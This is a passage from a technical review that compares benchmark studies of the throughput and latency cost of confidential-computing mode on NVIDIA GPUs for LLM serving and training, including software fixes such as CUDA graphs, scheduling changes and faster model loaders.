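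A newer design described by LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, might avoid much of this penalty. The GPU passes results between the drafting and checking stages without involving the CPU, which reads the tokens one step late to decide, for example, whether an answer has ended. LMSYS didn't test the design in confidential mode, where copying the tokens to the CPU could still block the scheduler unless a separate thread handles the copy.

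The serving program affects the overhead at least as much as the load does. When Verma and Drean used TensorRT-LLM instead of stock vLLM, the increase in time per token fell to about 1%.

The serving program alone doesn't predict the loss, however. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, found overheads of 1–13% for vLLM and 3–66% for SGLang, the reverse of the ranking in the Blackwell tests. Their abstract doesn't name the GPU generation, so these may not be Blackwell results. They also found that queuing often made the increase in total latency for live requests twice the throughput overhead for a fixed batch of work.

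### Tests with a capped request rate

The smallest loss in Yin and Wang's serving results came from a test that limited demand. A client sent 1.19 requests per second to GPT-OSS-120B, and the server produced 1,193 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,180 with it on, a loss of 1.1%. Over a long run, output in such a test is

output = min(arrival rate, service capacity) × tokens per answer.

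With requests arriving at 1.19 per second and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the server can't produce more than about 1,190 tokens per second, however fast it is. Suppose it could produce 3,000 tokens per second normally and 2,000 in confidential mode. It would lose a third of its capacity but still answer every request, so the measured loss would be close to zero. The measured 1.1% loss may only mean that the last answers finished slightly later.

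Confidential mode slows responses and leaves less spare capacity for peaks in demand. A fleet with idle time could run in this mode for months with almost no loss of output, then be unable to meet demand at its busiest hour.

### First tokens and restored context

Confidential computing can also delay the first token, which throughput figures may not show. Asad and Grunseid found that it raised average time to first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds (58%) for Qwen3-8B on stock SGLang with 64 concurrent requests. For Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design prevents the server from overlapping successive steps whether confidential computing is on or off, time to first token rose 2–8% and throughput fell 1.7–2.8%.

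The largest increase came from restoring saved context. During prefill, a model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. When GPU memory fills up, a server can move the caches of idle conversations to CPU memory and copy each one back when its user returns. This sends a lot of data over the slow path between CPU and GPU.

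Yin and Wang tested confidential computing with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and about 1.1 GiB of cached context per request. Time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds on a B300, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, it rose by 43%.

Slower copying accounts for only 84 of the B300's extra 530 milliseconds. Moving 1.1 GiB takes 21 milliseconds at the normal speed of 55.5 GB/s and 105 milliseconds at the confidential speed of 11.3 GB/s. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to competition between the bulk copies and the small transfers that schedule each step. The server may also save much more cache than it restores. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM's default policy wrote gigabytes of cache to CPU memory and read back only megabytes.

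Park and Thans found that swapping caches could raise total latency by as much as 50% compared with recomputing them. For services with long conversations or shared documents, this delay could be a bigger problem than losing a few percent of decode speed.

### Noise between runs

Asad and Grunseid measured MiniMax four times on eight GPUs with 32 requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Two single runs showed losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, and two sets of five runs had median losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. In a similar setting with 1,024-token answers, the loss was 5.2% in one series and 7.0% in another. A difference of two or three percentage points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

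By that standard, the variation within NVIDIA's long-prompt column could all be noise. The difference between its two columns is less likely to be noise, because short prompts lost 4–5 points more than long ones at 32, 64 and 128 requests. The drop from 14.4% to about 3% as MiniMax's answers lengthen is far too large to be noise, and the two intermediate lengths follow the same trend.

The evidence that four GPUs lose less performance than eight is weaker for MiniMax. Asad and Grunseid report a standard deviation of under 2% for the eight-GPU runs in each mode. If it were 2%, a loss calculated from two five-run medians would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between the 1.5% loss on four GPUs and the 3% loss on eight. Verma and Drean found larger differences for Kimi K2.6, which makes it credible that four GPUs lose less, but not that halving the number of GPUs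 halves the loss.

Results can differ between benchmark setups by more than the noise. Yin and Wang report normal-mode speeds of 3,302, 4,522, 4,653 and 5,070 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, with corresponding losses of 13%, 21%, 22% and 26%. The runs differ in their settings and in whether they include warm-up. Verma and Drean report that, with four requests, Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs kept 52% of its throughput in one table and 43% in another. Comparisons within one series are more reliable than comparisons between papers, or even between two tables in the same paper.

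### Blackwell compared with Hopper

Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on busy Hopper servers and 25–30% on busy Blackwell servers, both with stock vLLM. A common explanation, which Yin and Wang also give, is that Blackwell computes faster, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of each step. The RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, lost about 10% in a test where the B300 lost 26%, which supports this explanation.

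The H200 results suggest that the B300's higher speed only partly explains its larger loss. Confidential mode reduced Qwen3.6-27B's throughput from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second on the H200, a loss of 11%, and from 4,522 to 3,550 on the B300, a loss of 21%. If both servers handled 128 requests at once, confidential mode added 4.6 milliseconds to a 36.6-millisecond step on the H200 and 7.8 milliseconds to a 28.3-millisecond step on the B300. With the H200's delay, the B300 would have lost 14%. By this estimate, the B300's higher speed explains about 3 of the 10 percentage points between the two losses, and its longer delay explains the other 7. The servers may have run different versions of vLLM, so part of the longer delay could come from software.

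Blackwell's slower kernel launches probably lengthen the delay too, and on multi-GPU servers so does the loss of multicast.

In Yin and Wang's test, the B300 in confidential mode produced slightly more tokens per second than the H200 did with confidential mode off, even though confidential mode slowed the B300 by a larger percentage than it slowed the H200.

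## How much of the cost software changes recover

An on/off benchmark measures a loss without explaining it. Changing one part of the software and measuring again tests a suspected cause, and also shows how much of the loss an operator can avoid. If X is throughput, the share of the gap that a fix closes is

R = (X_fixed − X_on) / (X_off − X_on).

The baseline, X_off, should come from the fastest non-confidential server, because that is what an operator gives up by adopting confidential mode. Some published recovery figures use a slower server instead, which makes the fix look better.

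### Recording launches in a CUDA graph

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates one decode step for eight requests and uses no serving software. Each step has five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, one more to score the vocabulary, and a readback of the chosen token. On a B200, they compared a version that launched all 181 kernels separately with one that recorded the whole step in a single CUDA graph.

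| Launch method | Off (µs per step) | On (µs per step) | Reported slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04 |

The graph cut the added time of confidential mode from 3,714 to 89 microseconds per step, a 98% reduction. It shortened the normal step by only 5%.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the result to the extra 12 microseconds per launch that they measured separately. But 181 launches at that rate add about 2.2 milliseconds, only 60% of the 3.7 milliseconds observed. Either a launch takes longer in this program than in the separate test, or some multiplications launch more than one kernel. The experiment shows that graphs remove the delay, but it supports the formula less strongly.

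On a real server, graphs remove most of the time that confidential computing adds, but much less of the percentage loss in throughput. In the vLLM test of Qwen3.5-9B, turning graphs on cut the added time per step by more than 90%, but the throughput loss fell only from 48% to 33%. The loss fell less because graphs also cut the step time with confidential computing off, from 32.5 to 4.5 milliseconds.

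Graphs can also cover prefill, and NVIDIA lists this among its optimisations for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid's results for Nemotron-3-Super-120B suggest that prefill graphs help both modes about equally. With 16 simultaneous requests, average time to first token fell from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds in normal mode and from 1,114 to 380 in confidential mode. With 32 or 64 requests, the gap between the modes grew slightly. Prefill graphs are worth using, but on this model they recovered little of the confidential overhead.

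### Turning off overlapped scheduling

Serving programs normally keep the CPU and GPU busy at the same time. NVIDIA's *Overlap Scheduler* explains that in TensorRT-LLM, the CPU processes the results of step n − 1 while the GPU runs step n. The GPU already has the last token in its memory, so it can start the next step before the CPU has read that token. This takes one extra decoding step but raises throughput, and NVIDIA turns it on by default.

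vLLM's version is called async scheduling, and the flag `--no-async-scheduling` turns it off. The server then runs a step, reads back the tokens, and only afterwards prepares the next step. Yin and Wang tested the flag on a B300 with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 requests at once.

| Scheduling | Off (tokens/s) | Off (ms per token) | On (tokens/s) | On (ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (default) | 4,522 | 23.64 | 3,550 | 31.10 |
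| One step at a time | 4,153 | 26.56 | 4,104 | 26.92 |

In normal mode, overlap saved 2.9 milliseconds per token. In confidential mode, it added 4.2.

The flag raised confidential throughput by 554 tokens per second, closing 57% of the 972-token gap. The loss fell from 21.5% to 9.2%, so the operator would need 10% more GPUs instead of 27%. Yin and Wang emphasise a smaller loss of about 1%, measured by comparing two servers that both run one step at a time. That figure fairly measures confidential mode's direct overhead under this schedule, but a server without confidential mode would normally keep overlap on, so the operator still loses 9.2%.

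Overlap stops helping because blocking copies hold up the scheduling thread, but that doesn't fully explain why the server is slower with overlap than without it. Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to overlapped copies queuing for the same secure channel while the program still spends time setting up and coordinating several streams. Their patches give this explanation limited support. Removing the extra stream and its waits saved only 0.7 milliseconds per token, and reusing buffers on the default stream saved 0.5 milliseconds.

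Another possible explanation is that the small uploads for the next step have to wait for the current step to finish. With overlap on, vLLM sends them while the GPU is busy, and in confidential mode each call may block the CPU until earlier GPU work finishes. With overlap off, the GPU is idle when the uploads arrive. This would explain the very long copy calls in Yin and Wang's profile, but confirming it would require a trace of the secure channels.

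The reversal doesn't occur everywhere. On an H200, overlap raised throughput in normal mode by 10%, from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second, but made almost no difference in confidential mode (3,133 without it and 3,106 with it). On the B300 with 512 requests, the two schedules also performed about the same in confidential mode.

### Moving the readback to a worker thread

Turning overlap off gives up something useful. A better fix keeps the overlap and moves the blocking copy out of the scheduler's way:

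1. The GPU chooses the next tokens and keeps them in its own memory.
2. The scheduling thread hands the readback to a second CPU thread, the worker.
3. The worker starts the copy and waits while the data pass through the bounce buffer.
4. Meanwhile, the scheduling thread prepares and launches the next step.
5. Code that needs a token, for example to send it to the user, waits for the worker at that point.

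The copy takes as long as before, but the GPU no longer sits idle during it. Verma and Drean report that both TensorRT-LLM and NVIDIA's patched SGLang work this way.

Yin and Wang added a worker thread to vLLM with a patch of about 30 lines. While the thread waits inside a CUDA call, it releases Python's global interpreter lock, which normally lets only one thread run at a time, so the scheduler can continue. The table compares the patch with the scheduling flag, using the fastest normal server as the baseline throughout. One row uses the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the others use Qwen3.6-27B.

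| Fix and setting | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential, before | Confidential, after | Gap closed | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, B300, 128 requests | 4,522 | 3,550 | 4,104 | 57% | 9.2% |
| Flag, B300, 128 requests, later series | 4,653 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 22% | 17.1% |
| Flag, B300, 512 requests | 6,020 | 5,026 | 5,004 | −2% | 16.9% |
| Flag, B300, mixture of experts | 5,282 | 3,981 | 4,296 | 24% | 18.7% |
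| Flag, H200 | 3,497 | 3,106 | 3,133 | 7% | 10.4% |
| Worker, B300, 128 requests | 4,653 | 3,629 | 3,942 | 31% | 15.3% |
| Worker, B300, 512 requests | 6,020 | 5,026 | 5,518 | 49% | 8.3% |

The headline recovery of 57% is the best result for the flag, which recovered only 22% in a second series with the same model and load. The worker patch closed about half the gap, bringing the server to 92% of normal throughput (5,518 of 6,020). Yin and Wang mistakenly describe this as closing "up to 92%" of the gap. They could not repeat the B300 worker test before returning the hardware, but a version for the H200 raised confidential throughput by 6–7% at loads from 64 to 512 requests, which supports the proposed mechanism.

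Asad and Grunseid report a much larger recovery on SGLang, from a loss of 34–39% to under 1%, but the two figures come from different models. The unpatched server ran Qwen3-8B with 16-bit weights (about 16 GB), while the patched server ran Qwen2.5-72B with 4-bit weights (about 36 GB). The larger model's decode steps take longer, so its percentage loss would have been smaller even without the patches.

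With 16 requests, confidential mode added 2.2 milliseconds to Qwen3-8B's 4.2-millisecond step, a loss of 34%. If step time grows in proportion to the weights, the same delay would cause a loss of about 19% on the larger model. By this rough estimate, the change of model could explain nearly half of the fall, and the patches would explain the rest.

Asad and Grunseid also give one pair of before-and-after measurements that seems to come from a single setup, which makes it better evidence for the patches than the headline comparison. The patches cut time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode. Asad and Grunseid don't name the model, but the times are close to those of Qwen3-8B with 64 requests.

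The comparison still doesn't isolate the worker's effect, because the patch set also stops requesting pinned memory and replaces the unreliable event timers. The "under 1%" figure is also for only one combination of prompt and answer length. Across ten combinations with 32 requests, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Work on other serving programs is less advanced. Verma and Drean say that early changes to vLLM cut Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments. A cut of that size would reduce the throughput loss in their short-prompt Gemma test from 22% to about 14%.

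### Loading models and restoring context

Yin and Wang's largest speedup was in model loading. GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model with 59 GiB of files, took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with vLLM's default loader. Their loader transfers data faster by using extra CUDA contexts. Eight workers, each with its own context, copy different parts of the model to the GPU at the same time. Fast copies within the GPU then put the parts in place.

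Contexts are slow to set up, so the loader has to reuse them. A version that made a new context for each of the model's 15 files took 254 seconds, barely faster than the default. The fastest version creates the contexts before loading begins and removes them in the background afterwards.

| Loader, confidential mode | B300 (s) | RTX Pro 6000 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM default | 287.1 | 287.4 |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 | 66.8 |
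| fastsafetensors, an existing fast loader | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Eight reused contexts | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Contexts created in advance | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Yin and Wang give no loading times for normal mode, so the 34-fold speedup doesn't measure how much of the confidential overhead the loader recovers. The default loader took 287 seconds and moved only 0.22 GB/s, about a fiftieth of what one context can carry in confidential mode, so most of that time must have been spent on something other than the encrypted link's bandwidth. About 90% of the total saving came from switching to fastsafetensors, which wasn't designed for confidential computing.

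The best time, 8.4 seconds, corresponds to 7.6 GB/s, below the 11.3 GB/s that a single context reached in bulk copying. That time also excludes the seconds spent creating contexts in advance. Still, cutting a swap from five minutes to ten seconds makes swapping practical for a service that often changes models.

Similar changes also shorten the delay in restoring saved conversation context. On the B300, turning off async scheduling cut the time to first token after a restore from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost the 405 milliseconds of normal mode. This suggests that nearly all the added delay came from bulk copies competing with the scheduler's small ones. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang configured vLLM to move a block of context to CPU memory only after it had been used at least twice. The amount copied out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.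 Copying less would help a normal server too, but they report no normal-mode run of this change, so their results don't show how much of the improvement is specific to confidential mode.

PipeLLM, an earlier approach on the H100, predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts them in advance, while the GPU is busy with other work. This hides the encryption time unless the prediction is wrong, in which case the encryption work is wasted. Yin and Wang consider this complementary to their own fixes, since they found that the secure copy channels limited transfers more than encryption speed did. PipeLLM's method should help most on machines like the H100 server that Yang and colleagues tested, where data was copied about as fast as one CPU core could encrypt it.

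### What software cannot remove

Serving software cannot remove Blackwell's NVLink encryption or restore multicast, and it probably can't avoid the fixed delay per exchange between GPUs. Copies between CPU and GPU remain slower than normal even with many contexts. Verma and Drean are more hopeful about slow kernel launches and expect later drivers to include some of the fixes that serving programs must now make themselves.

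In multi-GPU inference, launches during prefill could explain much of the few percent of throughput still lost after patching. Better software could reduce those launches further, so Asad and Grunseid may be too pessimistic in treating the loss as a hardware limit. Yin and Wang likewise describe a remaining 5% loss on a mixture-of-experts model as irreducible, because routing tokens to experts needs small transfers at every step. They didn't count those transfers, and a serving program that kept the routing on the GPU might avoid them.

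### Which fixes are standard

Programs run unmodified under NVIDIA's confidential computing, as the company advertises, but many run slowly until someone changes the serving software. These fixes have reached users unevenly.

TensorRT-LLM seems furthest ahead. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists two relevant changes in pre-release 1.3.0rc7: a timer for choosing kernels that works in confidential mode, and a worker thread for two forms of speculative decoding, which lost the most performance in Verma and Drean's tests. Verma and Drean describe the same worker patch as a switch from pinned to pageable memory, so the patch may both add the thread and change the memory type. *Dynamo v1.4.0*, NVIDIA's software for serving models across many machines, uses a later TensorRT-LLM pre-release, 1.3.0rc22.

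SGLang records CUDA graphs in pieces by default but still labels the feature experimental and advises users to switch it off if it causes errors. The readback worker was a separate patch in mid-2026. NVIDIA's benchmark lists it alongside the standard SGLang 0.5.12 image, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that it was not yet standard in serving programs.

In the vLLM versions that Yin and Wang tested, overlap was on by default even in confidential mode. They propose that serving programs detect the mode and choose suitable defaults. Dynamo 1.4.0 has since moved to vLLM 0.26.0 and SGLang 0.5.16, several versions past those in the mid-2026 benchmarks, so operators should repeat the measurements before relying on the losses reported for stock software.

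### Direct access through TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would remove the reason for many of these fixes. A device gains direct access to a confidential virtual machine's private memory in five steps:

1. The virtual machine checks signed evidence of the device's identity and firmware.
2. The CPU and device agree on keys, and their hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them.
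3. The device locks its configuration so that the host can't alter it unnoticed.
4. The virtual machine checks the locked configuration and accepts the device.
5. The CPU then lets the device read and write private memory directly. If the configuration changes, the device leaves its trusted state and loses access.

Without the bounce buffer, copies could probably run in the background again, which would make the readback worker and the scheduling flag unnecessary.

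TDISP would not change NVLink encryption or let the switches do addition again. Its effect on kernel launches is harder to predict, because Verma and Drean found that most of the extra launch time is spent on setup before encryption, and some of that setup may remain.

None of the three Blackwell studies from mid-2026 measured TDISP. Asad and Grunseid describe it as a future direction and say that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. The most useful test would compare the bounce buffer, TDISP, and confidential mode off on the same server, because a comparison across hardware generations would mix the gain from TDISP with the effects of other changes.

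### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA attributes the "near-unencrypted performance" it claims for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack to NVLink and NVLink-C2C. NVLink-C2C connects CPUs directly to GPUs and is much faster than PCIe. Since the PCIe path causes most of the overhead in single-GPU inference on Blackwell, replacing it could change the results considerably. The performance of a model split across many of the rack's 72 GPUs would depend heavily on the speed of encrypted exchanges between them.

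NVIDIA's claim for Rubin comes without measurements comparing performance with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA similarly promised "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell, but stock vLLM lost between 11% and 57% in Verma and Drean's tests. Patched software came much closer to what NVIDIA promised, so the Rubin claim may also hold only for software that NVIDIA has tuned.

Rubin racks are already available for benchmarking, and in November 2026 vLLM published a comparison of a Vera Rubin rack and its Blackwell predecessor, both running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A similar benchmark with confidential mode on and off, using both stock and tuned software, would test NVIDIA's claim directly.

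## Training: emulated and direct measurements

Published slowdown factors for training in confidential mode range from 1.11 to 81.8. The highest come from an emulation of encrypted links between GPUs. Tests on real eight-GPU servers gave factors of 1.11 to about 1.48.

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. A backward pass then calculates the gradients, the changes to each weight that would reduce the error, and a small update to the weights completes the step. Most traffic in training runs between GPUs, so the slow path between CPU and GPU matters less than in inference, at least within one server.

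### Counting encryptions in data-parallel training

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then combine their gradients in an all-reduce and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

PyTorch starts this exchange before the backward pass ends. It collects gradients in buckets and launches an all-reduce whenever a bucket fills, while the GPU computes the next gradients. Larger models fill more buckets. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted five all-reduces per step for ResNet-50, a small image model, and 142 for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without encryption, these exchanges took at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's running time.

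A ring all-reduce on n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) steps. If the links carry ciphertext, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another in every step. That makes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU, so k all-reduces require

4k(n − 1).

For GPT-2 XL on four GPUs, this is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations in every training step.

| Model | All-reduces per step | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
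| ResNet-50 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| GPT-2 XL | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

Going from two GPUs to eight multiplies the number of operations by 7, but each GPU sends only 1.75 times as many bytes because the pieces get smaller. The formula therefore estimates the added time well only if an operation takes about as long for a small piece as for a large one.

### The emulated slowdowns

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California emulated encryption between GPUs by writing their own GPU code for AES-GCM and running it around every exchange. They did not measure NVIDIA's own encryption because NVIDIA had not released drivers for training on several GPUs with encrypted links in one confidential virtual machine. According to the August release notes from NVIDIA (2025), each confidential virtual machine could still use only one B200.

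Authentication was the difficult part because each step in calculating an authentication tag depends on the result of the previous step, whereas a GPU can encrypt many blocks of data at once. The team split the tag calculation into as many as 65,536 shorter chains that could run in parallel.

| GPUs | Average slowdown factor, six models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.68 | 41.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 81.8 |

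The average slowdown of 8.68 is probably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large values. On four GPUs, the least affected model slowed by a factor of 3.29 and the two GPT-2 models by more than 41 each, so an ordinary average would be at least 16.

Larger buckets greatly reduced the overhead. Lee and colleagues varied the bucket size for GPT-2 XL and measured the cost of encrypting and authenticating each exchange, relative to the default. The last column multiplies that cost by the number of exchanges.

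| Bucket setting | Exchanges per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

With 400 MB buckets, the slowdown factor fell to 1.62 on two GPUs and 3.03 on four, or throughput losses of 38% and 67%. Larger buckets allow less communication to overlap with the backward pass, but this matters little when encryption takes most of the time.

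The slowdown factor of 3.03 is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also report that the larger buckets made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the factor from 41.6 to only 5.7. Reducing it to 3.03 would require a speedup of 13.7. It is also odd that the nine exchanges at the 400 MB setting, listed at 430 MB each, total only 3.9 GB, while the other settings total 6.0–6.9 GB.

Lee and colleagues also tested fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and gathers the rest when it needs them. With encryption, GPT-2 XL took 21% longer to train on two GPUs. The small number of encryption and decryption operations explains this limited slowdown better than the smaller exchanges that Lee and colleagues credit, since sharded training normally sends about 50% more data than ordinary data parallelism. Each GPU performed one encryption and one decryption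 in each of the five exchanges per step, for a total of 10 operations instead of 568.

### Why the emulation overstates the slowdown

To validate their code, Lee and colleagues trained the same models on one H100, first with NVIDIA's real confidential mode and then with their emulation. The running times differed by 16% and 13% for two ResNet models and by an average of 1.3% for the language models. They attribute the differences to their CPU encryption, which reached 1.82 GB/s, while NVIDIA claims 4 GB/s.

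This test used a single GPU, so it could not validate the emulation of gradient exchange between GPUs, which matters most. On two GPUs, encryption took over 93% of the running time for both GPT-2 models, nearly all of it for traffic between the GPUs. The close match for language models is also weak evidence, because text takes up so little space that even a poor emulation of the CPU–GPU path would hardly change the total.

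NVIDIA's Hopper leaves GPU-to-GPU traffic unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated hardware, so neither uses general-purpose GPU code for this encryption. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that NVIDIA may use special hardware. They reject Hopper's mode as a model because they assume an attacker who can tap the links. That is a reasonable security assumption, but it doesn't make their code's speed representative of NVIDIA's products.

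The reported times imply that the emulated encryption was very slow. The shortest normal step reported for any model on two GPUs is about 200 milliseconds. If GPT-2 XL's normal step took at least that long, the 41.6-fold slowdown added at least 8.1 seconds to it, or 4.8 milliseconds per operation. Each operation handled about 11 MB, a quarter of a 44 MB bucket, so the code processed at most 2.3 GB/s. Yin and Wang's encrypted link between two B300s carried 510 GB/s, over 200 times as much.

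GPT-2 XL has about 6.2 GB of gradients, so in a ring all-reduce across eight B200s, each GPU sends 10.9 GB. A rough estimate using the link speeds and fixed delays measured on Blackwell is that confidential mode would add about 4 milliseconds per step, or 10 if the non-confidential server used multicast. That is 2–5% of a 200-millisecond step, even if none of it overlaps with computation. Slower kernel launches would add more, but far too little to make the step 82 times as long.

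The GPT-2 tests also used a batch of one example per GPU, which Lee and colleagues say was all that fitted in memory. The gradients are the same size however many examples a GPU processes, so communication takes up a larger share of training time when the batch is tiny. Training software can add up gradients over several small batches before exchanging them. With 16 batches per exchange, the slowdown factor of 3.03 would fall to about 1 + 2.03/16 = 1.13.

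The emulation is more useful as a warning about accelerators whose links lack encryption hardware. The resulting recommendation to send fewer, larger messages probably applies to NVIDIA's hardware too, since each exchange there also has a fixed delay.

### Direct measurements on eight GPUs

NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark covers only inference, so the direct evidence on training comes from Confidential.ai and Tinfoil.

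Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s with Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. The dense model had 41 billion parameters and used tensor parallelism. The mixture-of-experts model had about 43 billion and used expert parallelism.

Verma and Drean fine-tuned models with another NVIDIA toolkit, NeMo AutoModel. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. They ran each setting once in each mode and took the median speed after warm-up, typically over 80–100 steps.

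| Study | GPUs | Training job | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Mixture of experts, 43B | 1.11 | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense 41B, 16-bit | 1.13 | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense 41B, 8-bit | 1.24 | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full | 1.22 | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | 32.3% |
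| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full | 1.27 | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | 29.7% |

Asad and Grunseid's headline range for training is 10–13%, which omits their 8-bit result. They label the range as 16-bit in one of their summary tables, but not in their final table or their advice on budgeting.

The paper's timings contradict its explanation for why 8-bit training slows down more, which is that the arithmetic takes less time and encrypted communication therefore takes up a larger share of the step. With confidential mode off, the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit step at 13.95 seconds. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to the 8-bit step and 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit step, but the two delays should be about equal if the same encrypted traffic caused both.

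The 8-bit method may add many small operations. It tracks the largest values in the model's tensors to scale numbers to fit in 8 bits, and the GPUs may have to share those values. Each extra launch or exchange has a fixed delay in confidential mode. On this setup, 16-bit training was the better choice in either mode, but developers whose 8-bit training is normally faster could lose some of that speed advantage in confidential mode.

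Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypted communication. In their separate link tests, an all-to-all took about 1.15 times as long in confidential mode. For that alone to make training take 1.11 times as long, all-to-alls would have to take up 76% of the normal training step, which is implausibly high for a run they describe as tuned. For the dense model, all-reduces would have to take up 71% of the step, or less if losing multicast slows eight GPUs more than the four in the link test. Slower launches or fixed delays probably account for part of the slowdown.

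### Why the two companies' results differ

NVLink encryption can't explain why Verma and Drean found larger losses. Full fine-tuning lost 18% on their H200 server, which sent NVLink traffic unencrypted, while Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit training lost less on encrypted links. The lack of multicast may contribute. Verma and Drean describe it as a Blackwell problem, but NVIDIA's release notes list the driver's multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too.

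The LoRA results also suggest that exchanging encrypted gradients was not the main cause of the performance loss. LoRA lost more performance than full fine-tuning on both servers, even though it produces far fewer gradients.

Verma and Drean's explanation is that LoRA does less arithmetic per step but still needs much of the same coordination. A simple estimate supports them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and roughly half of it is for weight gradients, which LoRA mostly skips. A LoRA step therefore needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a full one. If the normal step shrinks by a third and confidential mode adds the same delay, the predicted losses are:

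| Model | Full fine-tuning, measured | LoRA, predicted | LoRA, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.0% | 24.8% | 32.3% |

The prediction is close for Llama and too low for Gemma. LoRA's adapters also add small matrix multiplications, each with its own launch, which might explain the shortfall. The estimate assumes that both kinds of fine-tuning process the same amount of text per step.

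Differences in step length could also explain much of the gap between the companies' results. Asad and Grunseid's dense steps took about 14 seconds, long enough to make many fixed delays unimportant. Verma and Drean don't report their step times, but their Llama recipes are named after SQuAD, a set of short reading-comprehension questions, so their steps may have been much shorter. Step length can't explain the whole gap, because Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model had the smallest performance loss with a normal step of only 2.16 seconds.

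Software is the other likely cause. Asad and Grunseid combined Megatron-core with TransformerEngine, a library of optimised kernels that merge several operations into one. Verma and Drean's toolkit worked with Hugging Face's Transformers, a general-purpose model library, and such code often launches more small kernels. Neither company counted kernel launches or reported whether its training runs used CUDA graphs. The communication library also matters. NVIDIA warns that NCCL 2.26.2 could slow programs by up to 10% in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, but Verma and Drean used a later version.

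Training one model with both sets of software, at several batch sizes, would show which explanation is right. A fixed delay per step would stay constant as the batch grew, while a delay from slower links under tensor parallelism would increase. Until then, Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit results are probably the better guide to large, well-tuned training runs within one server, while Verma and Drean's results are probably better for ordinary fine-tuning.

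### Training across many servers

Training runs for the largest models use thousands of GPUs, so gradients must also travel between servers. NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 lists GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data directly between network cards and GPU memory, as unsupported in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that it was still blocked in June 2026.

Messages therefore pass through the CPUs at both ends. The sending CPU decrypts its GPU's data and encrypts it again for the network, and the receiving CPU decrypts it and encrypts it again for its own GPU. The CPUs perform four rounds of cryptography per message, compared with none on the direct route. Network software also usually relies on pinned memory, and confidential mode doesn't let programs pin existing CPU memory for the GPU. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends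 beyond one server.

Asad and Grunseid's tests reached about 10 GB/s per GPU. Each GPU has its own secure session, so eight might reach 80 GB/s together. The fastest servers described in Google Cloud's *Maximize GPU network bandwidth in Standard mode clusters* have 3,600 gigabits per second (450 GB/s) of network bandwidth. The encrypted path could use only about 18% of that, unless software opened more CUDA contexts on each GPU.

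A model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient has 140 GB of gradients. In a ring of many servers, each server sends nearly twice that, about 280 GB per step. This takes 0.6 seconds at 450 GB/s and 3.5 seconds at 80 GB/s.

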